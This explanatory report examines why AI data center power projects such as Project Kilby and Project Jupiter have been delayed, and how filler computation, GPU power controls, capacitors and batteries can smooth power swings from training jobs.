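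Wear can also make turbines fail together, but over a longer time. Identical turbines that follow the same swings in demand for the same number of hours fatigue at a similar rate, so several may crack within a short period. Kilby's mix of large and small turbines might help because their shafts have different natural frequencies, but it would not protect the site from a disturbance in electrical frequency, which all the turbines share.

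This is why five nines requires engineering work as well as extra machines. The designers have to establish how turbines, batteries, controls and protective equipment respond together, including when a unit trips during a swing in demand. A shared outage of one hour uses up more than eleven years of permitted downtime, so even one per decade is too many, and running the finished plant for a few weeks would almost certainly not reveal an event that rare. Simulations can cover such events, but they need a realistic model of the data center's demand, which the power developer has to get from the customer.

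Kilby's developers have planned for fluctuating demand. Brian Boland, Joulent's chief financial officer, said in June that Kilby will rely on turbines, battery storage and multiple generating units until it joins the grid. According to Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026), the batteries will act as a "synthetic reserve" that absorbs fluctuations in the data center's demand and steadies the system when load changes suddenly or a generating unit trips.

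### What else could have moved the date

Boland's interview also complicates James's explanation. He called the timetable aggressive and said that early orders for turbines and high-voltage equipment had been critical to meeting Microsoft's 2028 time frame. In Argus Media's account, 2028 was the customer's date and Joulent was working to meet it. Six weeks later, his colleague James described 2028 as a postponement. Both can be true, because Microsoft may have settled on 2028 after hearing how long the engineering would take. But Microsoft may also have had no use for the power earlier, if its buildings and chips would not be ready. Microsoft did not address the choice of year in its public statement on the contract.

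The timing of the contract is the best-documented alternative explanation for the delay. In November 2025, Chevron expected to make its investment decision within a few months, but it still had no contract on 1 May 2026. On that day's first-quarter earnings call, its chief executive, Mike Wirth, said that the two sides were negotiating and could probably find a price that satisfied both. The eventual contract is take-or-pay, meaning that Microsoft must pay for the power whether or not it uses it. Chevron had good reason to wait for that commitment because it secures the revenue for a multibillion-dollar plant.

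The expected investment decision moved from early 2026 to the end of the year, and first power moved from 2027 to 2028. Both schedules leave roughly one to two years between the two, so the later decision could account for the whole delay even if the project needed no additional engineering. James's explanation could still be right, because owners usually want a settled design and a firm cost estimate before they commit, so slow engineering could have delayed the decision. A shortage of money looks less likely, since Gustavson said Chevron had already included Kilby in its financial guidance for 2026, as De Lombaerde reported in *Chevron to build gas-fired West Texas power plant, supply Microsoft* (2026).

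Chevron also still needed an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) before it could build the plant. By 1 May, Wirth said, the company had submitted the application. TCEQ's *Energy Forge One LLC* (2026), a public-meeting notice dated 10 June, still describes it as an application, and on 31 July Gustavson listed permitting among the steps still under way. TCEQ was processing the application under an expedited procedure, according to its *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit (NORI)*. These documents don't indicate that the permit was late, but without one in mid-2026, the plant had little time left to start in 2027.

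Late turbines are a weaker explanation. Manufacturers' lead times are now as long as seven or eight years, but Engine No. 1 had secured about 4 GW of turbines over the previous three years, and Wirth expected the first deliveries for Kilby in 2026. The timing of the smaller turbines is less certain because Chevron has not published their delivery dates. In May, Wirth described them as an addition to the large turbines, useful for "early scale-up and for some reliability." Their delivery dates matter more to the 2028 target than those of the large turbines because they will provide the first power.

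Grid access did not cause the delay. Governor Greg Abbott temporarily froze new grid connections for data centers in Texas, but Kilby can proceed without one.

Wirth's remark about the smaller turbines supports part of what James said. Reliability had at least some effect on the choice of equipment several months before James spoke to Malik. James is in a position to know the schedule, so his account is good evidence that Joulent allowed extra time to meet a demanding target. He does not say how many months this added, or separate the engineering from the negotiations and permitting going on at the same time.

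The connection to power swings is even weaker. James did not make it in the article, and the best support for it is Boland's description of the batteries, which shows that fluctuating demand was part of the design problem. But the batteries also cover the sudden loss of a turbine. An islanded plant with a steady load would need that too, along with spare units and coordinated controls, if its customer wanted five nines. Swings probably added to the work, since they affect every unit at once and force designers to test more combinations of events. How much they added is unknown, because no public document separates the time spent on swings from the rest of Kilby's engineering schedule.

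A 2027 start would have been difficult in any case. When Chevron signed the contract in June 2026, it had eighteen months until the end of 2027 to obtain its air permit, make the investment decision and build the first phase of the plant.

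## Other delays and outages, and how far power swings explain them

Several other troubled projects are further along than Project Kilby, so power swings have had more ways to affect them. Before a site draws power, swings can delay its start only by adding engineering, testing or equipment to the schedule. As operators switch on new halls, swings can trip generators or disturb the local grid, which delays the next phase and the site's progress to full load. Over a longer period, swings can wear out equipment and leave a finished site running below capacity.

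Low availability can also lose more supply over time than a late opening, because the loss recurs. A 1 GW campus that opens six months late loses 6 gigawatt-months of supply once. One that opens on time but takes a year to climb steadily from zero to full load loses the same amount. At 80% availability, the figure an anonymous financier gave Malik for some sites, a 1 GW campus would lose 2.4 gigawatt-months every year, and its total loss would exceed 6 gigawatt-months during the third year.

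| Site | Effect | Reported cause | Reported link to power swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Later start | Air permit and gas pipeline | None |
| Nebius, New Jersey | Slower ramp | Late deliveries and slow installation | None |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | Slower ramp | Permits, redesign, weather and construction | None |
| Unnamed new phases of data centers | Slower ramp | Unstable local power lines | Asserted by a storage company |
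| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Curtailed operation | Power and cooling equipment | None, but possible |
| Off-grid site in Virginia | Turbines out for 24 hours | Not stated | None, but possible |

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a 2.5 GW campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle will rent as part of Stargate, its data center program with OpenAI. Gentin (2026) reported on 5 November, in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, that some of the buildings are finished but have no power. The records are unusually complete and concern a permit and a pipeline.

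The developers first planned two gas-turbine plants, East and West. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year faces a long federal review, so they asked for enforceable caps just below that amount. At full capacity, the East plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developers requested a cap of 248.9. State regulators judged caps that close to 250 tons unenforceable. The developers lowered both requested caps to 245 tons, but the public submitted about 7,155 comments and the state ordered a hearing. In April 2026, the developers withdrew the applications and filed a new one for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. Oracle (2026) said in its letter supporting the new application that the fuel cells would replace the diesel generators as well as the turbines.

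Power swings could have made the original permit harder to obtain. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their rated load, and that nitrogen oxide emissions jump below that point. Many dips below that level would use up a 1.1-ton margin. But this connection is only a possibility, because the objection on record was to the size of the margin, and nothing in the firm's account of the filings suggests that regulators raised fluctuating load.

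The new design still needed gas. The pipeline company Transwestern had agreed to begin deliveries by 15 August 2026, and in January it applied for a fast-track federal certificate. In March, New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The developers failed to resolve that objection within 30 days, so the commission opened a full review. The state refused the route again in July. Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the start date had slipped to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues considered even that date optimistic. They found that the commission had not approved any of 33 comparable projects before the public comment period closed, and they expected the first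 gas in April or May.

Meanwhile, an attempt to speed up the permit led to a dispute that paused the case for almost four weeks. The New Mexico Environment Department had scheduled a hearing for 19 October, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). The developers' lawyers wanted it sooner because the department had to decide by 23 November, and News From The States reported that the hearing officer was moving it to September. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, then asked the state's Supreme Court to intervene. Searchlight New Mexico reported that the group complained of a "trial by ambush" because the officer had accelerated the hearing and denied requests for evidence. The court halted the proceeding on 23 August and, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*,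 let it resume on 17 September.

By late October the timetable was unrealistic, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026), though neither the department nor the hearing officer would officially say so. A few days later, the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone the hearing. No outcome of the 23 November deadline appears to have become public by early December. Work on the power plant cannot start without the permit and had not started by 19 October, according to Gentin's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

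It is unclear how late the campus will be. It was originally scheduled to operate in the last quarter of 2026, but in June Oracle told investors that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027. That same month, SemiAnalysis forecast 2029. By September, the firm expected gas in spring 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. Because its forecast changed so much in three months, the latest dates are unreliable and could be too early or too late.

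Power swings have not caused the delay so far, but they may still affect the later stages. Fuel cells respond slowly to changes in load, so the site will need supercapacitors to cover the difference. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that it will need about 1.6 GW of them, whereas the largest precedent they cite is 58 MW. If that equipment is difficult to commission, swings could slow the ramp to full load.

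### New phases that came on slowly

The two best-documented slow ramps have ordinary causes. Both cases appear in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, which compares company statements with satellite images.

The cloud company Nebius expected 100 MW at its New Jersey campus by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW by mid-December. The developer, DataOne, had planned to finish the first 50 MW building in four months, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. In December, satellite images showed crews still installing chillers for the second half of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

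Core Scientific was due to deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including capacity at its campus in Denton, Texas. It blamed delays on permits, design changes for Nvidia's GB200 chips, bad weather and construction problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion also contributed. They give no cause for the explosion, and transformers fail for many reasons, so the explosion isn't evidence of damage from power swings.

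The only claim that power swings have held back new phases comes from an opinion article in the trade publication Utility Dive by Amanda Simonian, chief marketing officer of the storage company Terraflow. Jon Parrella, who spoke to Malik, is also from Terraflow. Simonian wrote that utilities had stepped in "in a few cases", and that a utility can require a newly energized phase to be disconnected because its fluctuating demand is destabilizing the local feeder, the line that supplies it. This is technically plausible, since swings set off overload alarms near Dominion Energy's 100 MW data center.

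The article is weak evidence, though, because Simonian names no utility, site or date. She writes of a few cases but also says that such conversations "are not rare", and she recommends long-duration batteries, which her company develops. A utility that ordered a large customer off the grid would normally have a record of it, so documents could confirm or refute her account.

Data centers also disconnect from the grid without being ordered to. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when one disconnected from PJM, the grid serving 13 states. The disconnection was itself a large power swing, but the account does not explain why it happened or mention any effect on the data center's schedule.

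### Outages at Abilene and in Virginia

Wear from power swings should show up at finished sites. Two outages have attracted attention, and Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, from July 2026, is the main account of both.

One was at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built. Axios wrote that it "reportedly went offline for days at a time" because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Outages that long are serious because a single three-day shutdown limits a site to 99.2% availability for the year. The reported problems also involved the same kinds of equipment that Malik's sources said were wearing out. But Axios gives no dates and does not say how much of the campus went down or which part failed first. Its description would fit a battery worn out by power swings, but also a frozen pipe or a badly configured controller.

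The Virginia case involved a much smaller off-grid data center, whose gas turbines stopped for 24 hours in July. The site switched to diesel generators, which added fumes to air already smoky from Canadian wildfires, and neighbors complained of burning lungs and noise. The on-site plant failed, but the computers may never have lost power. The shutdown of the whole turbine plant suggests that a shared cause stopped all the turbines, but Axios does not say whether that cause was a power swing.

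xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis has the opposite kind of record, with reported swings but no reported delay. Holbrook and colleagues write that its demand jittered by 10 to 20 MW several times a second while it ran on gas turbines. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries. This supports the premise of the anonymous claim that turbines cracked there, though not the cracks themselves. It also shows that swings need not postpone an opening, because xAI had the site running within a few months and dealt with the problem afterward.

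### The dispute over late projects in 2026

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not be running by the end of the year. This is the most widely quoted estimate of how common delays are. The firm tracks 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, all announced since 2024 and totaling 190 GW.

The method compares announced dates with signs of progress. Developers had promised at least 16 GW across about 140 projects. Latitude Media reported that only 5 GW of this was under construction and that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. The remaining 11 GW or so showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, and only ten months of the year were left. On those figures, 69% of the capacity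 would be late, so Sightline's range must allow for some unusually fast construction or for work it had not detected. As a rough check against the previous year, 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late and 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

Some news outlets made the estimate more severe when they repeated it. TechSpot applied the 30% to 50% range to data centers in the United States, although Sightline's figure was global. It also wrote that the projects would be "delayed or canceled", but a project that misses December may simply open in March. Other outlets, drawing on an April Bloomberg article that used Sightline's data, claimed that half of American data centers faced cancellation or delay.

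Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute both that claim and the data behind it. They say Sightline counted about 12 GW due in the United States in 2026, with 5 GW under construction. Their analysis of satellite images found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone, excluding sites that other developers were building for them. They also argue that most of the supposedly late capacity was never realistically going to open in 2026. For example, the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but planned to open only 50 MW of it in 2026. Some public estimates counted the whole 1.2 GW as due that year, which inflates the possible delay 24-fold.

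SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, and most of the evidence for its accuracy comes from SemiAnalysis itself. Over six months, its forecast for the large cloud companies' own North American sites at the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and its forecast for leased sites by less than 5%, though a stable forecast can still be wrong. But the objection about the denominator is sound. If 8 GW out of 16 GW is late, the delayed share is half, but it falls to a quarter if a fuller count finds another 16 GW on schedule. Sightline's figure is best read as a warning about announced projects, and SemiAnalysis's as a forecast for projects with land, equipment and power already arranged.

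### Whether anyone counts power swings

Neither firm lists power swings as a cause of delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline attributes delays to power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. "Power constraints" here means difficulty getting enough electricity, not difficulty keeping its use steady. Knuhtsen and colleagues sort delays into unrealistic announcements, overoptimistic construction schedules, and permitting or local opposition. No public dataset of data center delays appears to have a category for power swings.

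Some delays caused by power swings could be hidden in the existing categories. A developer that orders extra batteries to absorb swings and then waits for them would appear under equipment shortages, and a plant that trips repeatedly during testing under construction and commissioning. The amount hidden this way is limited, though, because most of the capacity Sightline expected to be late had no visible construction in February. Swings could have delayed those projects only through their design or financing.

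SemiAnalysis comes closest to supporting Malik's claim about delays in its discussion of on-site power. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that design and uptime considerations were "slowing down some FIDs", or final investment decisions, for such projects. By their account, a power plant for an islanded 1 GW data center costs about $5 billion, and lenders want a long-term contract with a reliable customer before they finance it. The customer wants a credible design and timetable before signing, but the developer needs money early to pay the equipment deposits that would make the timetable credible. Uncertainty about how the plant will handle swings can therefore hold up the contract, the loan and the equipment order together.

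Investors also have little operating history to help them answer such questions. Christian Okoye, whose firm Occam Edge analyzes infrastructure risk, told Axios that investors lack insight into how reliable off-grid data centers are. His firm tracks 12 projects, totaling about 10.6 GW, that plan to use on-site generation as their main power supply.

The SemiAnalysis remark is somewhat credible because the firm doesn't sell batteries or generators and is otherwise enthusiastic about on-site power. It expects on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing capacity by the end of 2026. But Holbrook and colleagues do not name the delayed decisions, count them or attribute the delays to power swings. An islanded plant also has to supply its own inertia and enough current to trip a circuit breaker during a short circuit, even if the data center's demand never changes.

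## Steadying demand inside the computers

A power swing begins in the GPUs, so operators can shrink it before it reaches the generators or the grid. They can give the GPUs extra work during each pause, which uses more electricity, or store energy beside the GPUs during the pause and release it afterward. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia tested or simulated both approaches in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). They had power measurements from a large training job on Nvidia's H100 chips.

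They also describe the limits a utility may place on such a job. The utility can restrict how fast demand rises or falls, in megawatts per second, and how far it fluctuates within a second or less. It can also restrict fluctuations at frequencies that endanger equipment. In one example, the band from 0.1 to 20 Hz may contain at most 20% of the fluctuations' total energy. The H100 job would break that rule, because most of its fluctuation lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The upper end of the band requires a fast response, because one cycle at 20 Hz lasts 50 milliseconds.

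### Filler computation

Filler computation is work with no useful result, usually matrix multiplication, that a GPU runs while the training job waits. A second useful job could run during these pauses instead, but the GPU would have to save and restore that job's state each time, which would slow both jobs.

Filler work has to start promptly to prevent a dip in power demand and stop promptly to avoid slowing the training job. The GPU's most reliable power readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, so Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks the GPU's activity counters every millisecond instead. When activity drops below a set level, Firefly starts multiplying matrices. It could hold a GPU at its full rated power, and it slowed training by less than 5%.

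It had other drawbacks. Constant monitoring tied up processor cores and bandwidth that the training job might need. The filler also shared a software context on the GPU with the training job, so a fault in the filler could crash the training job. Cloud customers usually control their GPUs directly, so a cloud provider would need each customer's cooperation to run it.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another way to detect a pause. A small program repeatedly sends the GPU a nearly empty task and times how long it takes. The task finishes almost at once if the GPU is idle, but has to wait if the GPU is busy. In Oracle's example, the program averages the times of 100 tasks and waits no more than 25 microseconds for each, so a batch takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. It can detect a change in two batches, or about 5 milliseconds.

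Oracle reports minimal slowdown but gives no figure, and its published power trace comes from a synthetic workload. A 5% slowdown would add ten days to a 200-day run, and Oracle says even a slowdown of that size can be too expensive on runs that last hundreds of days.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Meta's filler runs all the time instead of waiting for a trigger. Starting it at each pause would have required major changes to PyTorch, the software framework behind the training jobs, and the site's power readings were too slow to use as a trigger. The filler measures how long its own instructions take. When they slow down on one of the GPU's processing units, the training job needs that unit, so the filler backs off.

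The program draws up to about 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. On a cluster that filled the whole site, it removed the visible power pulses. This is the best evidence that filler works at scale, but Ardestani and colleagues do not report how much electricity it used. At 800 watts on every GPU, it would draw 66 MW. If it drew that much only during pauses, and pauses took up a fifth of the time, it would average about 13 MW.

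### Ramp limits and power floors

Starting with the GB200, Nvidia built similar controls into the GPU. Operators can set how fast the GPU's power may rise or fall, in watts per second, and a power floor that it maintains while a job is running. They can also set a stop delay, the time a GPU stays at the floor after its work stops. Nvidia's *Power Smoothing Information* lists further settings, such as when the floor switches on, and an option to save several profiles.

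The GPU's hardware counters trigger the floor, so it can respond faster than a separate program and requires no changes to the training software. The settings also depend on one another. Without a floor, a GPU with a strict ramp limit would return slowly to full power after every pause, which would slow every training step. A high floor shortens that ramp but uses more electricity during the pauses.

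Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of rated power on real GB200s, using an artificial load that switched on and off. They then used a simulator to apply a 90% floor to the H100 training job, which raised energy use by 10.5%.

Even a 90% floor, the highest setting on the GB200, may not satisfy a strict utility. The GPU can exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time. Operators can't set the ceiling for those peaks below 110%, so power can still vary by 20 percentage points. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to fluctuate by only 10 MW, the operator would need to add filler computation or storage.

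Sources also disagree about how long the feature lasts. The GB200 has a counter that tracks the feature's wear, which depends on how often operators use it and how much extra energy it burns. Choukse and colleagues call the expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and says the feature is not a practical long-term answer. Neither publishes test data. Nvidia employees helped write the Choukse assessment, and Oracle gave its estimate while presenting its own alternative.

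Operators can also lower the GPUs' maximum power. Oracle says they often do this until they are confident that a job's demand is safe. This lowers the peak of each swing and saves electricity, but it slows the computing. Meta projects that lowering a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces its performance by 5%, and lowering it to 900 watts by 12%.

### Staggered work

In principle, staggering the GPUs' work could remove the swing without using extra electricity. Suppose a site draws 1,000 MW while computing and 500 MW during a pause that takes up a fifth of each training step. If the operator split the GPUs into five equal groups and started each group's pause a fifth of a step after the previous group's, exactly one group would be paused at any moment. Four groups would draw 200 MW each and the fifth 100 MW, so the site would draw a constant 900 MW.

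The groups would need identical step lengths and precise timing to stay out of phase. They couldn't belong to one ordinary training job, because its GPUs have to pause together. Asynchronous training lets GPUs carry on with slightly outdated results. Choukse and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate or the training less stable, but they still urge researchers to look for less synchronized methods. Staggering is much easier when a job starts, since operators can bring up groups of GPUs one after another.

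Letting GPUs exchange some results while they are still computing partly fixes the problem. This shortens the pause and speeds up training, so engineers already do it where they can. Most large jobs still pause noticeably at the end of each step.

Operators could also keep a training job away from the most dangerous frequencies. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) proposes a check before the job starts. It estimates that the power demand of 100,000 H100s would swing by 66.7 MW. With training steps of one to ten seconds, the main demand cycle would fall between 0.1 and 1 Hz, a range in which distant parts of a large grid can oscillate against each other. Changing the step length could move the cycle away from a resonance with almost no extra electricity. Demand would still swing, though, and the operator would need to know the grid's resonant frequencies,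 which utilities do not routinely share.

### Capacitors in the power supplies

Storage avoids most of the waste because it saves energy during the pause instead of burning it. Nvidia added capacitors to the power supplies of its GB300 racks, which each hold 72 GPUs. The capacitors take up about half of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. They charge when the GPUs need less power than the supply is drawing and discharge when the GPUs need more, without instructions from the training software.

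The capacitors work alongside two other controls. At the start of a job, the GPUs raise their power limits gradually. If their average power falls to idle levels, a second control burns electricity while they wait. It switches off immediately if the job resumes and otherwise tapers off.

In a test on a GB200 rack training a language model, the new power supplies cut peak demand from the grid by 30%. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that this was "a moderate big deal" because of Nvidia's dominance, but noted it was limited to the company's high-end systems.

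Sixty-five joules could run a 1,200-watt GPU for only 54 milliseconds. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, raises the storage to 400 joules per GPU and lets the GPUs track how full the capacitors are. Nvidia says this reduces peak current by up to 25%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, which refers to power, not current, in a particular test.

The extra storage matters more than either percentage suggests. To flatten a regular cycle completely, a capacitor has to hold

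energy = swing × D × (1 − D) × step length

where D is the share of the step that the GPU spends at high power. For a 1,200-watt GPU that drops by half, with D at 80%, this comes to 96 joules for each second of step length. Sixty-five joules would flatten steps of up to about 0.7 seconds, the shortest in Ko and Zhu's data. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its projections for one Rubin system. If such a GPU also dropped by half, 400 joules would flatten steps of up to 2.8 seconds, which covers Ko and Zhu's whole range. Deeper swings would shorten that, as would any energy that the capacitors cannot release.

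Nvidia also says the new design "eliminates the need for massive battery packs" to protect against large power transients. That claim is plausible for ordinary training steps but not for a crashed job. If a GPU's power dropped by 1,500 watts and the site had to spread the drop evenly over ten seconds, storage would need to absorb 7,500 joules, almost 19 times what Rubin's capacitors hold. Without a battery, the GPU would have to burn that energy.

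### A battery in every rack

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a larger store of energy, built at Stanford University, that sits between a rack and its supply line. Coils and capacitors filter out fluctuations shorter than about 50 milliseconds, and a battery handles slower ones. A circuit measures the rack's current and makes the battery oppose any change, so smoothing doesn't depend on software, which only keeps the battery near half charge.

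The battery's contribution then fades, and the supply from the grid gradually catches up with the rack:

rate of change of grid power = β × (rack power − grid power)

The team set β to 0.1 per second, so the grid covers a tenth of the remaining gap each second. After 30 seconds, about 5% of the original gap is left. The rack's draw from the grid never changes by more than 10% of its rated power per second.

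*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, a later paper by the same team (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), shows that the energy the battery has to absorb equals the drop in power divided by β. If a 10 kW rack's power drops by 80% and β is 0.1, the battery has to absorb 8 kW divided by 0.1, or 80 kilojoules. That is only 0.3% of the prototype battery's 7.4 kilowatt-hour capacity. The battery is so large because it also has to take in the full 8 kW immediately, and small batteries can't charge that fast.

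A filter needs more energy storage to hold demand to a slower ramp. In the later paper's power trace of a 40 MW cluster, demand fell at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault. A filter could limit this to 2 MW per second, but according to the paper, even a top-of-the-line 200 MW gas turbine may ramp at only 0.5 MW per second. Matching that turbine would require a filter with four times the energy storage, which matters most at an islanded site.

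In tests with a programmable load, the 10 kW prototype stayed within its ramp limit. It also used 19% less energy than filler computation in a comparison based on power traces from an old two-GPU server. The savings would probably be smaller on a real training run. The team attributes much of the difference to the filler's warm-up of about 41 seconds, which is negligible in a job that lasts for weeks.

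The battery life forecast is also encouraging but uncertain. An aging model predicted that the battery would take about 60 years to lose a fifth of its capacity on one H100 trace, and about ten years on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. The Uptime Institute told Malik that some smoothing batteries had lasted only weeks or months. The forecast and the institute's account could both be right, because shallow cycles wear a battery much less than deep ones, and each swing uses less than 1% of the prototype's capacity. The institute did not say what kind of batteries failed or how large they were. Jensen and colleagues say that battery life needs more experiments.

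Choukse and colleagues also concluded that the rack was the best place for storage. A battery at the edge of the site would leave the equipment between it and the racks exposed to the swings. Pooling storage across racks would bring little benefit, because their power demand rises and falls together. If one rack's battery fails, only that rack's swings get through. But they doubted that rack storage could economically cover starts and stops, which need far more energy than training steps. They recommended using GPU controls for starts and stops and storage for the other swings.

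### 800-volt racks and Heron Power

Racks will need new wiring as well as storage. Data centers have traditionally supplied racks with direct current at 48 volts, which worked when a rack used about 30 kW. AI racks now exceed 100 kW, and Jensen and colleagues cite designs for 1 MW. Current is power divided by voltage, so a 1 MW rack would need about 20,800 amps at 48 volts but 1,250 at 800 volts. The lower current would cut resistive losses in the same copper conductor by a factor of almost 280.

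Moving to higher voltage gives designers a chance to put storage in the new power equipment, though the voltage itself does not reduce power swings. EasyRider's prototype runs at 400 volts and is intended for 400- or 800-volt racks. Future racks will probably contain batteries for outages anyway, and Jensen and colleagues suggest combining those with the smoothing system.

Heron Power is still developing its equipment for Nvidia's higher-power 2027 servers. Malik does not describe how the equipment works, how quickly it responds or how much energy it loses.

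| Method | Trigger and speed | Cost in speed or electricity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | A pause, within about 5 ms at Oracle; always on at Meta | Under 3% slower at Meta; extra electricity not reported | In use |
| GPU power floor | Low activity, through GPU hardware | 10.5% more energy in a simulation | Available since the GB200 |
| 65-joule capacitors | Any change in power, immediate | Small storage losses | Shipping with GB300 racks since 2025 |
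| 400-joule capacitors | Any change in power, immediate | Small storage losses | In full production, according to Nvidia, with shipping planned for the second half of 2026 |
| EasyRider battery | Any change in current, immediate | Small battery and conversion losses | 10 kW prototype |
| Heron Power's equipment | Not published | Not published | In development for 2027 servers |

### How much electricity filler wastes

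The site in the earlier example draws 1,000 MW for 80% of the time and 500 MW for the other 20%, an average of 900 MW. Keeping it at 1,000 MW throughout with filler computation would add 500 MW for a fifth of the time, or 100 MW on average. That comes to 876 gigawatt-hours a year and would raise the site's energy use by about 11%. A floor at 90% of full demand would add an average of 80 MW, or about 700 gigawatt-hours a year, but demand would still swing by 100 MW.

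The slowdown adds to the waste. If filler also makes each job take 3% longer, the site uses about 14% more electricity for the same amount of training.

Malik reports that critics object to this waste while demand for electricity is surging, but operators have reasons to accept it. Oracle could deploy filler quickly on machines it already owned, whereas new hardware is expensive and slow to install. Oracle says that without smoothing, operators often have to run GPUs below full power, which makes training slower or more expensive. Ardestani and colleagues add that the chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. For an operator, burning extra power can be cheaper than leaving GPUs idle or wearing out a turbine.

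This is a good argument for filler as a stopgap, but weaker where storage is available. If a battery returned 90% of the energy it took in, it could hold the same site's demand at about 908 MW. Its losses would average 8 MW, or roughly 70 gigawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of what filler adds. Peak demand would also fall by 92 MW, enough to run about 10% more GPUs on the same 1,000 MW supply. Ardestani and colleagues call power the main constraint on building AI data centers, and filler uses some of it without training anything.

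## Batteries, supercapacitors and flywheels on site

Storage inside the racks can smooth the power swings during a training step, but a crashed job or a failed turbine can leave supply and demand mismatched for minutes. Developers cover these longer gaps with a battery storage system, usually rows of containers near the switchgear. The battery charges when the site's demand falls below a target, normally a slowly changing average, and discharges when demand rises above it, so the generators can run close to the average.

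A battery can smooth power demand only if it has room to absorb power when demand drops and enough charge to supply power when demand rises, so operators who want smoothing hold it near half charge. Losses and small measurement errors push it away from that level. The rack battery built by Jensen and colleagues drifted to about 62% charge after a few hours without the software that corrects its charge level.

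If the battery and the generators supply the computers in parallel, the generators still have to follow any swings in demand that the battery doesn't absorb. A developer can instead put the battery between the generators and the computers, so that the generators only charge the battery and its inverters supply the computers. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that Tesla has suggested this arrangement to make generators run more smoothly and last longer. The drawback is that all the site's power then passes through the battery's electronics, which must be rated for the whole load and lose some of the energy.

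### Power, energy and cycle life

Suppose a training campus swings between 1,000 MW and 500 MW every four seconds, with two seconds at each level. To hold the generators at 750 MW, a battery has to discharge at 250 MW for two seconds and then charge at 250 MW for two seconds. It therefore needs a power rating of at least 250 MW. The energy involved is tiny:

250 MW × 2 s = 500 megajoules, or about 0.14 megawatt-hours (MWh)

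Two electric cars store roughly that much. If the cycle lasted eight seconds instead of four, the energy would double but the power rating would stay the same.

Longer events determine how much energy the battery has to hold. During checkpoints, power drops steeply and shoots up again tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Institute (2026). If demand stayed 250 MW below the average for 30 seconds, the battery would have to take in 2.1 MWh. A crashed job would require more storage. Jensen and colleagues cite a ramp rate of 0.5 MW per second for a 200 MW gas turbine, so five such turbines would need 200 seconds to reduce their output by 500 MW. In that time the battery would have to absorb 13.9 MWh, a hundred times as much as in one ordinary half-cycle, starting at a rate of 500 MW.

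Repetition creates the third requirement. The campus goes through 7.9 million of these four-second cycles a year, and the battery discharges 0.14 MWh in each. That adds up to about 1.1 terawatt-hours. Engineers express such totals as full cycles, counting one whenever the battery has discharged an amount equal to its capacity, in however many small pieces. The example battery spends half its time discharging, so

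full cycles per year = 4,380 / (hours the battery could run at 250 MW)

| Battery | Stored energy | Full cycles a year | Share of capacity used in each swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours at 250 MW | 500 MWh | 2,190 | 0.03% |
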